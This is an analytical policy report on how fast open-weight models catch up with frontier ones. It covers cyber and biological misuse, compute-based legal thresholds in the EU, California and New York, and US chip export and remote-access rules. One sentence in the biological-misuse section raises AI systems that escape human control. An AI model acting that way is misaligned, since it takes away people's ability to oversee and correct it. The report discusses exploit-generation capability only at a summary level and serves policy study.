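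Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's developer has written a repair and users have installed it. Publishing the repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox repairs into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. For those flaws, GLM-5.3's lag behind the frontier did not protect users who were still waiting for the update. Software companies could shorten the time between publishing a repair and updating users' software, which needs no control over chips or models.

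Many organisations will also be slow to act. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The same article notes that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it. Open models can therefore help defenders too, but most hospitals, unlike Hugging Face, don't employ AI engineers.

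AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that successfully attacks one might fail against a well-run company. It would have a better chance against the organisations that are slowest to prepare. A buffer of four to seven months is probably enough for a large software company to search its own code for vulnerabilities, but much too short for a hospital to replace old equipment.

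### Biological misuse

None of the measured lags covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. Still, part of the buffer appears to have gone already. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched experts on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry in 2024 and now exceed them by up to 60%. If open models were no more than a year behind, they had reached the experts' level by the end of 2025. Guiding someone through laboratory work is harder than answering questions, but AISI finds that models are getting better at it too. Toner had already concluded that the buffer had begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens.

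Defences such as new vaccines and monitoring networks usually take years, so a buffer of months covers only the start of the work. DNA suppliers could introduce screening much sooner. Pilz and colleagues note that screening can work even when the knowledge is widely available, because an attacker still needs the material. Screening would therefore stay useful after the buffer ended.

Having the better model may not help defenders much against biological threats. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Specialised biology models can also take little compute to train. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, one hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. A small laboratory could be the first to train a dangerous biology model, and then defenders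 would get no warning from the large developers.

Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict development itself when a danger has no adequate defence, for example by pausing particular lines of research. They think governments should create the means to do this in advance. Toner agrees that adaptation might fail, because several threats could arrive at once or the necessary changes could take longer than the buffer lasts. She is also less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

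She also worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Cheap RL could do this, because a program can often check whether an attack worked and so provide the score that training needs. If someone outside the leading companies trained a public base model this way, the capability might not appear at the frontier first, in which case there would be no buffer.

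## Whether compute, capability or the developer should trigger legal duties

If someone outside the leading companies uses cheap RL to give a public base model a dangerous skill, a government will learn of it early only if a law requires someone to test or report the model. Legislators have to write that law before they know which models will be dangerous, so they need a trigger, meaning a fact about a model or its developer that brings legal duties. The main laws on frontier models use training compute as the trigger. Critics would rather use what the model can do or who made it.

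Two hypothetical cases show how much the choice of trigger matters. In the first, a company trains a model with 8×10²⁴ FLOP and then gives it 5×10²³ FLOP of RL. In the second, a company trains a larger model with 3×10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights, and an outside firm gives the model the same amount of RL. At 25% of an H100's peak speed, the RL would take about 560,000 chip-hours, or $1.1 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run took about seven times as long as this kind of estimate would predict, so the true price might be nearer $8 million, which a well-funded start-up could still pay.

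### What a compute threshold is for

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, lists the practical advantages of using training compute to trigger legal duties. Compute is quantifiable, developers can estimate it before training starts, and regulators can check it afterwards. Models trained with more compute also tend to perform better. Because the largest training runs are so expensive, a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

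None of this makes compute a measure of danger, and Pistillo and colleagues don't present it as one. They describe a threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination, and they want every threshold to come with a procedure for updating it. Heim and Koessler had made the same case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), adding that compute alone shouldn't decide which precautions a developer must take. (Export rules and proposed treaties also contain compute thresholds, but there the number marks what is forbidden or needs a licence.)

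### The EU's rules and how to count

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start the lower tier at roughly 10²³ FLOP, for models that can generate language, images or video. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models.

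The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed this threshold, which can be before training begins. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

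The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. The changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on certain sexual imagery, but no change to the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new act of Parliament.

Counting compute toward the threshold is complicated, even though the threshold is a single number. The Commission generally wants developers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but it makes several exceptions.

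| Use of compute | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
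| Training a reward model, which scores attempts during RL | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

The list doesn't name rollouts, but they should count under the rule on synthetic data because they are private data that a model generates for its own training. Leaving them out would greatly understate the compute used in a wasteful run. It would have missed some 80% of the RL compute behind INTELLECT-2, for example. The Commission also accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

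Under a separate rule, a firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes legally responsible for the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A firm that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, firms that modify models take on these duties only in exceptional circumstances.

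The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

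New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same 10²⁶ figure, and its final version closely follows California's definitions.

| Law | 8×10²⁴ FLOP model with its developer's own RL | 3×10²⁵ FLOP model with an outside firm's RL |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Total of 8.5×10²⁴ FLOP, so no presumption of systemic risk | The original developer has systemic-risk duties; the outside firm has none |
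| SB 53 | Below 10²⁶ FLOP, so not covered | Total of 3.05×10²⁵ FLOP, so not covered |
| RAISE Act | Not covered | Not covered |

### How the two cases come out

The smaller model would need almost 12 times as much compute to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the larger one would need more than three times as much.

In the EU, the smaller model falls 15% below the threshold, and small accounting choices could put it above. With a 30% margin of error, an honest estimate of 8.5×10²⁴ FLOP is compatible with a true figure of 1.1×10²⁵. Epoch AI, in its piece written with Google DeepMind staff, reports that generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, an unusually extreme case. If the smaller model's developer spent a further quarter of its pre-training compute on synthetic data, the total would be 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP and the developer would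 have to notify the Commission. If it then made the data public, it could leave that compute out, and the same model would again be below the threshold.

Further RL would also count toward the threshold, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle. The smaller model would exceed the threshold during its fifth round of RL of this size.

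With the larger model, the outside firm isn't near any threshold. Its RL uses one-sixtieth as much compute as the original training, and it would need to use twenty times that amount to reach the one-third threshold. If the original developer had done the same RL, it would have had to include the effects in its risk assessment. When the outside firm does it, the resulting model could be identical, but nobody who knows what the RL involved has a duty to assess it.

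The original developer may still have to think about such changes in advance. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the risks of a modification that large, which implies that it should foresee the risks of smaller ones. A company that publishes the weights of a 3×10²⁵ FLOP model would then have to consider what $1 million of RL could do to it. The company could do this only before release and only for the uses it thought of.

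DeepSeek's models show how badly the one-third test can fit RL. If an outside firm had done the RL that turned V3 into R1-Zero, it would have used between 1% and 6% of the compute that would make a modifier responsible. Yet the model's score on AIME 2024 rose fivefold, which is a significant change in capability by any ordinary standard. The Commission's underlying criterion is significant change, and the one-third test is only a proxy for it, so the Commission could still treat the firm as responsible. But a firm that had read the FAQ would have good reason to believe it had no duties.

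The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently pass the test, but expects more to pass as firms use more compute for them. Cursor's Composer 2.5 would already pass, because Cursor used several times as much compute on it as went into the base model. The test therefore covers a company that uses a lot of compute to modify another developer's model, but not one that greatly improves a model with little compute.

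It also leaves a gap just below 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose an outside firm adds 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP of training to a model that took 8×10²⁴. The firm isn't responsible for the new model because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the original developer never reached the threshold. The combined training comes to 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP, so a single company that did all of it would have had to notify the Commission.

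According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The RL in both invented cases uses one-sixtieth of that compute. SB 53 has no separate threshold for modifications. It defines a frontier developer by the compute it has itself used or plans to use, so an outside firm that gave a 2×10²⁶ FLOP model a little RL would probably not be covered.

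### What a FLOP count leaves out

The laws count a FLOP of RL the same as a FLOP of pre-training, even though it can add far more capability. Legislators could give RL a higher weight. The smaller model would cross the EU threshold if each FLOP of RL counted as more than four FLOPs of pre-training, and the outside firm would pass the one-third test if each counted as more than twenty. But no single weight would be right for long, because the return on RL falls as a developer does more of it. Epoch AI doubts that simple updates to the thresholds will be enough, because nobody understands well how the stages of training interact.

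Some compute that clearly improves a model doesn't count at all. If the 8×10²⁴ FLOP model had learned from a teacher that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, none of the teacher's training would count in the EU. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth. Training reward models is also exempt, although Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's researchers credited a "universal verifier" for part of their success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

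Epoch AI is right that these omissions make the count less informative, but counting the omitted compute would cause other problems. The developer of a student model often doesn't know how much compute was used to train its teacher. If the teacher's training counted in full, a tiny model taught by a frontier model to sort customer emails would trigger the same duties as the frontier model. Public text on the internet now includes a lot of model output, so nearly every new model has learned something from older ones.

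As a compromise, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation took more than $5 million of compute. This threshold would exempt the email sorter, but it would also exempt most cheap distillation, since $5 million is more than three times the rental value of all the chip time used for INTELLECT-3.

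The other large omission is what happens after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model. These gains can come from extra inference, from the system around a model (such as tools or narrow fine-tuning), or from assets the developer lacks, such as a government's classified data. For inference, the paper cites a technique that brought a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters level with o3-mini, a much larger OpenAI reasoning model. For systems, it cites Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind project that gave a language model a debugger and a code browser and found a previously unknown software flaw. Most of the authors work for Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how governments regulate models, though they argue for adding to model-based rules rather than replacing them.

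Caparelli Piochi goes further in *The Inference Gap*, arguing that the way companies deploy models has made training-centred governance obsolete. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 but took about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP to train, below the EU threshold by a factor of almost three. This is good evidence that the threshold can miss a strong reasoning model. His argument about agents is weaker. He points out that one task can involve hundreds of calls to a model and that total inference can far exceed training compute. The second claim is plausible only for all of a model's users together, because a single task uses far too little compute. Five hundred calls to R1 at 100,000 tokens each would take about 4×10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of its training compute.

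### Why compute may still be a good first filter

The critics don't want to drop compute thresholds altogether. Epoch AI expects new frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the largest compute budgets. It suggests using compute to identify which models deserve scrutiny rather than to predict what they can do. Ord agrees that the most capable models are likely to be the ones that use a lot of compute, since they also benefit from extra inference.

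This reply is convincing for the leading companies, because their RL now uses a large amount of compute in absolute terms. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP on post-training for Grok 4, which is ten times the EU threshold before counting any pre-training. The more compute the leading companies use for RL, the less likely they are to fall below a threshold.

The case for a compute threshold is much less convincing for developers behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched GPT-5 within six months, used little more than half the compute set by the EU threshold. A threshold that excludes such a model isn't working as intended, unless its only aim is to monitor the leading companies.

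The AI Act is ambiguous about that aim. Its threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP, but it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level will move as models improve. The developer of a model above the threshold can therefore try to show that the model is no longer among the most advanced, and that the systemic-risk duties should not apply. This suits a regulator that wants to follow the frontier, but not one that wants to keep a particular capability from spreading.

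Regulators could lower the threshold to cover more followers, but they would have to keep lowering it as training became more efficient. Each cut would bring in more developers, most of them working on harmless products. Caputo doubts that the EU's AI Office has the staff to examine so many. He expects the 10²⁵ figure to be the cutoff in practice, even though the Act treats it only as a presumption, because officials can use it to decide where to look.

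### A lower threshold for models trained to reason

Ord suggests a more selective change. A law could cover every model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and also any model with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP whose post-training prepared it to use a lot of inference. This law would cover both invented models, assuming the RL teaches them to reason at length. It would also cover R1 and Kimi K2.5.

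This rule would greatly increase the number of covered developers. The Commission estimates that one ordinary language model with a billion parameters took 6.5×10²³ FLOP to train, so 10²⁴ FLOP is only about one and a half times the compute used for a very small model. The condition that a model be trained to reason wouldn't exclude many developers above that level, since such training is now a standard step. In practice, the lower figure would become the threshold for almost everyone. Ord himself warns that the rule would be more complex and would blur the clear line that makes thresholds useful.

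A 4-billion-parameter model, such as the Qwen model that matched o3-mini, would also fall below the threshold unless its developer trained it on more than 40 trillion tokens.

A legislator could narrow the rule by requiring a minimum amount of RL, but this could exempt important advances. A minimum of 10²³ FLOP would still cover both invented cases and would exempt a $38,000 run like the one worked out earlier. If R1-Zero's rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens, its RL took only about 1.3×10²² FLOP, so an outside firm could have repeated one of the best-known advances in reasoning without being covered.

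Ord's rule would also have to assign responsibility. If an outside firm turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model, the firm's work brings the model within the law. It would be logical to make the firm responsible, but hosted services such as Tinker let any customer make the same change with a short script. Holding the original developer responsible instead would make it answerable for work it never saw.

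### Triggers based on capability

A law could instead base duties on what a model can do. The AI Act already allows this. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria that include benchmark results, the number of users and the size of the model. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer, who can ask for a reassessment after six months. Ord notes that California would have to change SB 53 to use capabilities in this way.

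The Commission could therefore designate the 8×10²⁴ FLOP model if it proved capable enough, but it would first have to find out about the model. Under the Act, a model enters the systemic-risk class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, even below 10²⁵ FLOP, but at present only the compute tests create a duty to notify. The developer could be breaking the law without the Commission, or even the developer itself, realising it.

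With the larger model, the Commission would also have to show that the outside firm's RL changed the model enough to make the firm responsible for it, even though the RL used a twentieth of the compute specified in the Commission's own test. Benchmark scores from before and after the RL would be the natural evidence. This is probably the EU's best way to regulate an important modification that uses little compute, provided someone alerts the Commission.

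Testers also need to state how much inference a model had during a capability test, because the result means little without that information. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the maximum reasoning a model can do per call and run their tests for dangerous capabilities at that maximum. They would also keep records of the model's reasoning for high-risk uses. The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers of systemic-risk models to take inference into account, according to Ord, but it doesn't apply to models below the threshold.

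A limit per call doesn't cap total use by someone who can make many calls. It also has no effect on open weights, because whoever downloads them sets the limit. Caparelli Piochi accepts the point about open weights and would settle for disclosure in such models' documentation.

Goemans and colleagues describe a better question, which some developers have begun to ask: what could an actor with given resources get out of the model in a given time? A regulator might set the resources at $100,000 and three months. At the $46 that AISI paid for one long simulated cyberattack with GLM-5.2, that would buy over 2,000 attempts. It could instead pay for two RL runs at $38,000 each, with money left for testing the results. A realistic test of an open-weight model has to include some RL, since anyone who downloads the model can train it further in this way.

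This kind of test would help most with the larger model. Its developer could spend $1.1 million on RL before release and see roughly what the outside firm would later get. The test would be incomplete, because the developer would have to guess which skills others would train for and could imitate their RL only where it had tasks and a way to score them. Goemans and colleagues doubt that any developer can anticipate everything others will build on its model.

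A capability trigger works only after someone has tested the model, so it misses organisations that nobody is watching. Someone also has to decide which models to test. A law could make every firm that modifies a model test it, but then a hospital that fine-tuned an open model on radiological images would have to test whether it could help with cyberattacks. Thousands of organisations can now do narrow post-training, and almost all of them have ordinary purposes. To decide whose models to test, a regulator would need a sign of danger that is easier to check than capability, which compute was supposed to provide.

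### Triggers based on the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching legal duties to companies instead of models. The rules would apply to a company based on its overall activity, for example if it spent more than a set amount each year on AI research and development. They could then cover everything the company did, including how it protected its model weights and what it did with unreleased models.

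Basing duties on the developer removes many of the accounting problems. If a company that spends billions on AI trained the 8×10²⁴ FLOP model, it would have the same duties for that model as for its larger ones, and nobody would need to argue about synthetic data. The company would also be responsible for any RL it did on another developer's model.

Ord sees a further advantage in rules that apply to the company. A company can use large amounts of inference inside its own laboratory to train better models without telling anyone, and he worries that the EU's rules take effect only when a model reaches the European market. The Commission reads the rules somewhat more broadly than he suggests. It counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, if they are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights in the EU, and notification can come before training starts. But a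 model that a company used only to produce training data for its successor might still fall outside the EU's rules, and a rule about the company would cover it.

A rule for big spenders would not cover a start-up that trained the 8×10²⁴ FLOP model, or did the RL on the larger one, even though the model would be just as capable.

Revenue tests also narrow the law. SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to developers that meet a revenue test as well as the compute threshold. The revenue test does little to protect small companies, because the compute threshold already excludes them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s costs around $190 million at $2 per chip-hour and 30% of peak speed. A company that can afford this but has revenue below $500 million is probably a well-funded developer that has not yet sold much, and there is no obvious reason to think its models are safer than those of a company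 with more revenue. Research spending would be a better measure of what such a company can build.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. Under a threshold law, the regulator normally relies on the developer's own figures. An auditor could check the compute records, including whether the developer had counted its rollouts and private synthetic data, and could also check whether it followed its own safety plan. Audits would make a law more reliable for the companies it covers, but they wouldn't bring the start-up in either invented case under a law that exempts it.

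Requiring audits of everyone who post-trains a model would be disproportionate. A $200,000 audit would add almost a fifth to the price of the $1.1 million RL run, but would cost five times as much as a $38,000 run. Most organisations would stop post-training models or do it in secret.

Every trigger fails for a small organisation that post-trains a model cheaply. The $38,000 run takes about 1.7×10²² FLOP, half the lowest figure at which the Commission's fallback test makes a modifier responsible. A trigger based on the developer misses the organisation because its revenue and research budget are negligible, and one based on capability misses it because nobody tests its model unless they already suspect it. Goemans and colleagues suggest looking beyond the model and its developer to the cloud companies that run AI systems, and preparing society for capabilities that will spread anyway. The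 law can also place duties on the base model's publisher, which is usually large enough for a regulator to find, unlike the organisation that modifies the model.

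## Whether chip export controls still bind

Export controls limit which chips companies from certain countries can get, whatever they use them for, so they don't depend on finding the one small organisation that has trained a dangerous model. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022 and revised them repeatedly. The latest revision, in November 2026, restricts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The controls make very large training runs harder for Chinese developers, but they do little to prevent a small round of RL, which needs few chips and can use older or slower ones for most of the work.

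### From the H800 to the H200

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by designing the H800 with slower links, and DeepSeek later trained V3 and R1 on it. According to RAND, the Commerce Department recognised its mistake within a month of the rules coming out but didn't stop H800 sales until October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the 2023 rules replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its size. They also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries.

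Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, did arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but had more memory and faster access to it. In December 2024 the US government added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs reported. RAND objected that Chinese companies could still get this memory by buying H20s. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed in July to grant them.

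Nvidia and other supporters argue that these sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and take business away from Huawei, China's best-known designer of AI chips. Opponents reply that developers increasingly need chips for running models, which the H20 does well.

In January 2026 the government went further and opened a path for the H200, an H100 with more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had presumed it would refuse licences for such sales to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now reviews applications case by case when the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The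 H200, at 15,832, and AMD's MI325X, just under the limit at 20,919, both qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000, does not.

The seller must certify that the exports won't delay orders from US customers and that shipments of the product to China won't exceed half of those to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The bureau kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that wanted the same chips for sites abroad. A Chinese developer might therefore be allowed to own H200s in Shanghai but not in Malaysia, where it could still rent them.

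### Why slower chips can do most of the work

The speed of a chip's memory largely determines how fast the chip can generate text. An H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second, so it can read the 64 gigabytes of weights in the earlier 32-billion-parameter example about 62 times a second. It must do so once per token, which limits any one rollout to about 62 tokens per second. An H100 reads 3.4 terabytes per second, which limits it to about 53. Somala's *Ban the H20* likewise puts the H20 about 20% ahead when a chip handles few requests at once.

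The H100 does better when each chip generates many rollouts at once. The chip then reads the weights once for all of them, and with enough rollouts, arithmetic speed becomes the limit. For this model, the H20 would reach that limit at about 37 simultaneous rollouts and the H100 at about 290. But the chip also has to store data about the earlier text of every rollout, and long rollouts can fill its memory before the batch gets that large.

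The H20's slow arithmetic matters more for updating the weights than for generation. In the earlier estimate, H100s spent a little over 60% of an RL run generating and the rest updating. If H20s generated as fast as H100s but took 6.7 times as long to update the weights, the whole run would take about three times as long. Pre-training, which is nearly all arithmetic, would take almost seven times as long.

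A developer could avoid much of the RL delay by using each kind of chip for the work it does best. For example, a Chinese company that used 128 H800s to update the weights and a few hundred H20s to generate rollouts might have run INTELLECT-3's RL about as fast as Prime Intellect did.

Chinese companies had plenty of chips for this kind of work when Somala wrote in 2025. He cites an estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. He also estimates that a chip one generation old generates text 60 to 70% as fast as a current one. Many of China's supposed 10,000-chip clusters were unconnected machines in different places, which is a serious handicap for pre-training but much less of one for rollouts.

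Somala also argues that Chinese developers run models more efficiently. DeepSeek's R1 cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, so he reasons that China could do more inference than the US with a fifteenth of the hardware. This part of his case is weak because comparing one model from each country doesn't measure how efficient the countries are. RAND also doubted that DeepSeek had a real cost advantage, since some analysts thought its profit margins were thin. And DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them.

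### What the remote-access rule requires

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could usually rent them. The National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security warned suppliers at the time about data centres that trained models for Chinese companies. The bureau treated such training as a possible sign of military use but did not ban the rentals outright.

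The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and directly restricts the renting of advanced chips. It took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence, as an executive order requires.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries. These countries are China (including Macau) and others under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. Officials decide applications case by case. The bureau says it wants to keep these companies from running advanced models as well as training them.

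The 12 million TPP can be at one site or spread across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator that used three of its sites to generate rollouts for one training run would probably have to add up their TPP. Separate operators with no shared system probably wouldn't, so the rule doesn't cap the total compute that a Chinese company rents worldwide.

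Whether a customer is restricted depends on the nationality of its ultimate parent company, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese developer is covered. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also applies to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule by paying a foreign firm to do its RL on the same chips.

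Chip suppliers have to know who uses the data centres they sell to, and are expected to obtain each data centre's know-your-customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses or can't provide them, the law presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt. The controls still apply after delivery. A data centre that bought its chips for European clients and later gives Chinese clients access to more than 12 million TPP needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export.

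The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will reach prohibited users. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports each shipment monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, probably because the rule restores older licence requirements that covered much of the Middle East.

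Computing for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what products or posts to show someone, is exempt if the supplier reports it. The system must do nothing else, and one that generates text, images or software doesn't qualify. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption by giving operators that serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence. The exemption may ease the chip shortage, because a company that runs its recommendations on rented chips abroad can use more of its domestic chips for language models.

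Data centres that already served restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The deadline is 17 February 2027, according to the bureau's 1 December guidance, as reported by VOA.

### The dispute over legal authority

US export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology. When a company rents computing time, the chips stay where they are and the customer receives only the results. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

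The bureau now argues that a chip's owner makes a "transfer" when it switches the chip from a permitted use to a prohibited one, and the law allows the bureau to regulate transfers within a foreign country. WilmerHale questions whether this argument covers everything in the rule. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over cloud computing, which suggests it thought it lacked this power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

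The bureau also says that a 2023 control already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. On this reading, many operators broke the law for years without knowing it. The bureau encourages them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable".

The conditions on new shipments look easiest to defend, because they attach to ordinary exports. The bureau's position is weaker for chips already abroad when the rule took effect. Operators may comply anyway, since those that miss the deadline risk future export restrictions under the rule, and a data centre that can't buy new chips will soon lose customers to competitors that can.

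Even if the rule survives in full, it has a large geographical gap. The National Law Review concludes that the rule's text doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre, because those chips have never been exported.

### What fits below the trigger

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre exceeds the limit with its 758th H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

At 40% of peak speed, these chips could do

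758 × 9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.6×10⁶ seconds ≈ 8×10²³ FLOP per month

For the newer B200, the limit is 334 chips. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, more than twice the total for 334 B200s.

DeepSeek used 512 H800s for R1. If each has the same TPP as an H100, together they have 8.1 million TPP, about two-thirds of the limit. The table shows how long 757 H100s, the most that fit below the limit, would take to do this and other work. The last three rows assume the chips run at 40% of peak speed, and the others use the developers' own chip-hour figures.

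| Work | Size | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, R1 and their fine-tuning data | 147,000 chip-hours | 8 days |
| INTELLECT-3, including test runs | 740,000 chip-hours | 6 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V3, final run | 2.8 million chip-hours | 5 months |
| Kimi K2.5, by Epoch AI's estimate | 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP | 7 months |
| A run at the EU threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 months |
| A run at the Californian threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | Almost 11 years |

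A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips for a training run like R1's without anyone needing a licence. It could even train a base model like V3 in five months. The same chips could also support a fair amount of research. Khatri and colleagues' study of RL methods, for example, took more than 400,000 chip-hours on the B200 generation, which 333 such chips could supply in about seven weeks.

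A leading developer could not fit its whole research programme under the limit. The limit applies to all the chips in use at once, so a company that used 512 H100s for one run would have 245 left at that data centre for failed experiments, larger models and paying customers. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP on post-training for Grok 4. If that is right, the same work would take more than a decade under the limit.

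Contracts suggest how much computing power Chinese developers want. Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, in an Indonesian data centre. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, that would have paid for about 1,400 chips for three years, more than four times the limit.

TPP also measures the wrong thing for rollouts, because it counts arithmetic and ignores memory. About 5,000 H20s have the same total TPP as 758 H100s, 12 million, but could generate far more text when each chip handles few rollouts. The rule may not count H20s at all, since Nvidia designed them to fall outside the 2023 chip definitions.

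The January rule on H200s can also allow far more computing power than the November rule blocks. If US customers had bought 100,000 H200s, the cap would permit 50,000 for China, 66 times the number that triggers the remote-access rule. How tightly the controls bind therefore depends heavily on how many licences officials grant.

### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a late-November Reuters report carried by The Business Times, describes delays at two of China's leading developers. It relies on unnamed sources, and neither company responded to Reuters' questions.

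Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of these people said the release was delayed partly because of American companies' defences against distillation. The company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule probably did not cause the original delay, because it took effect only on 19 November.

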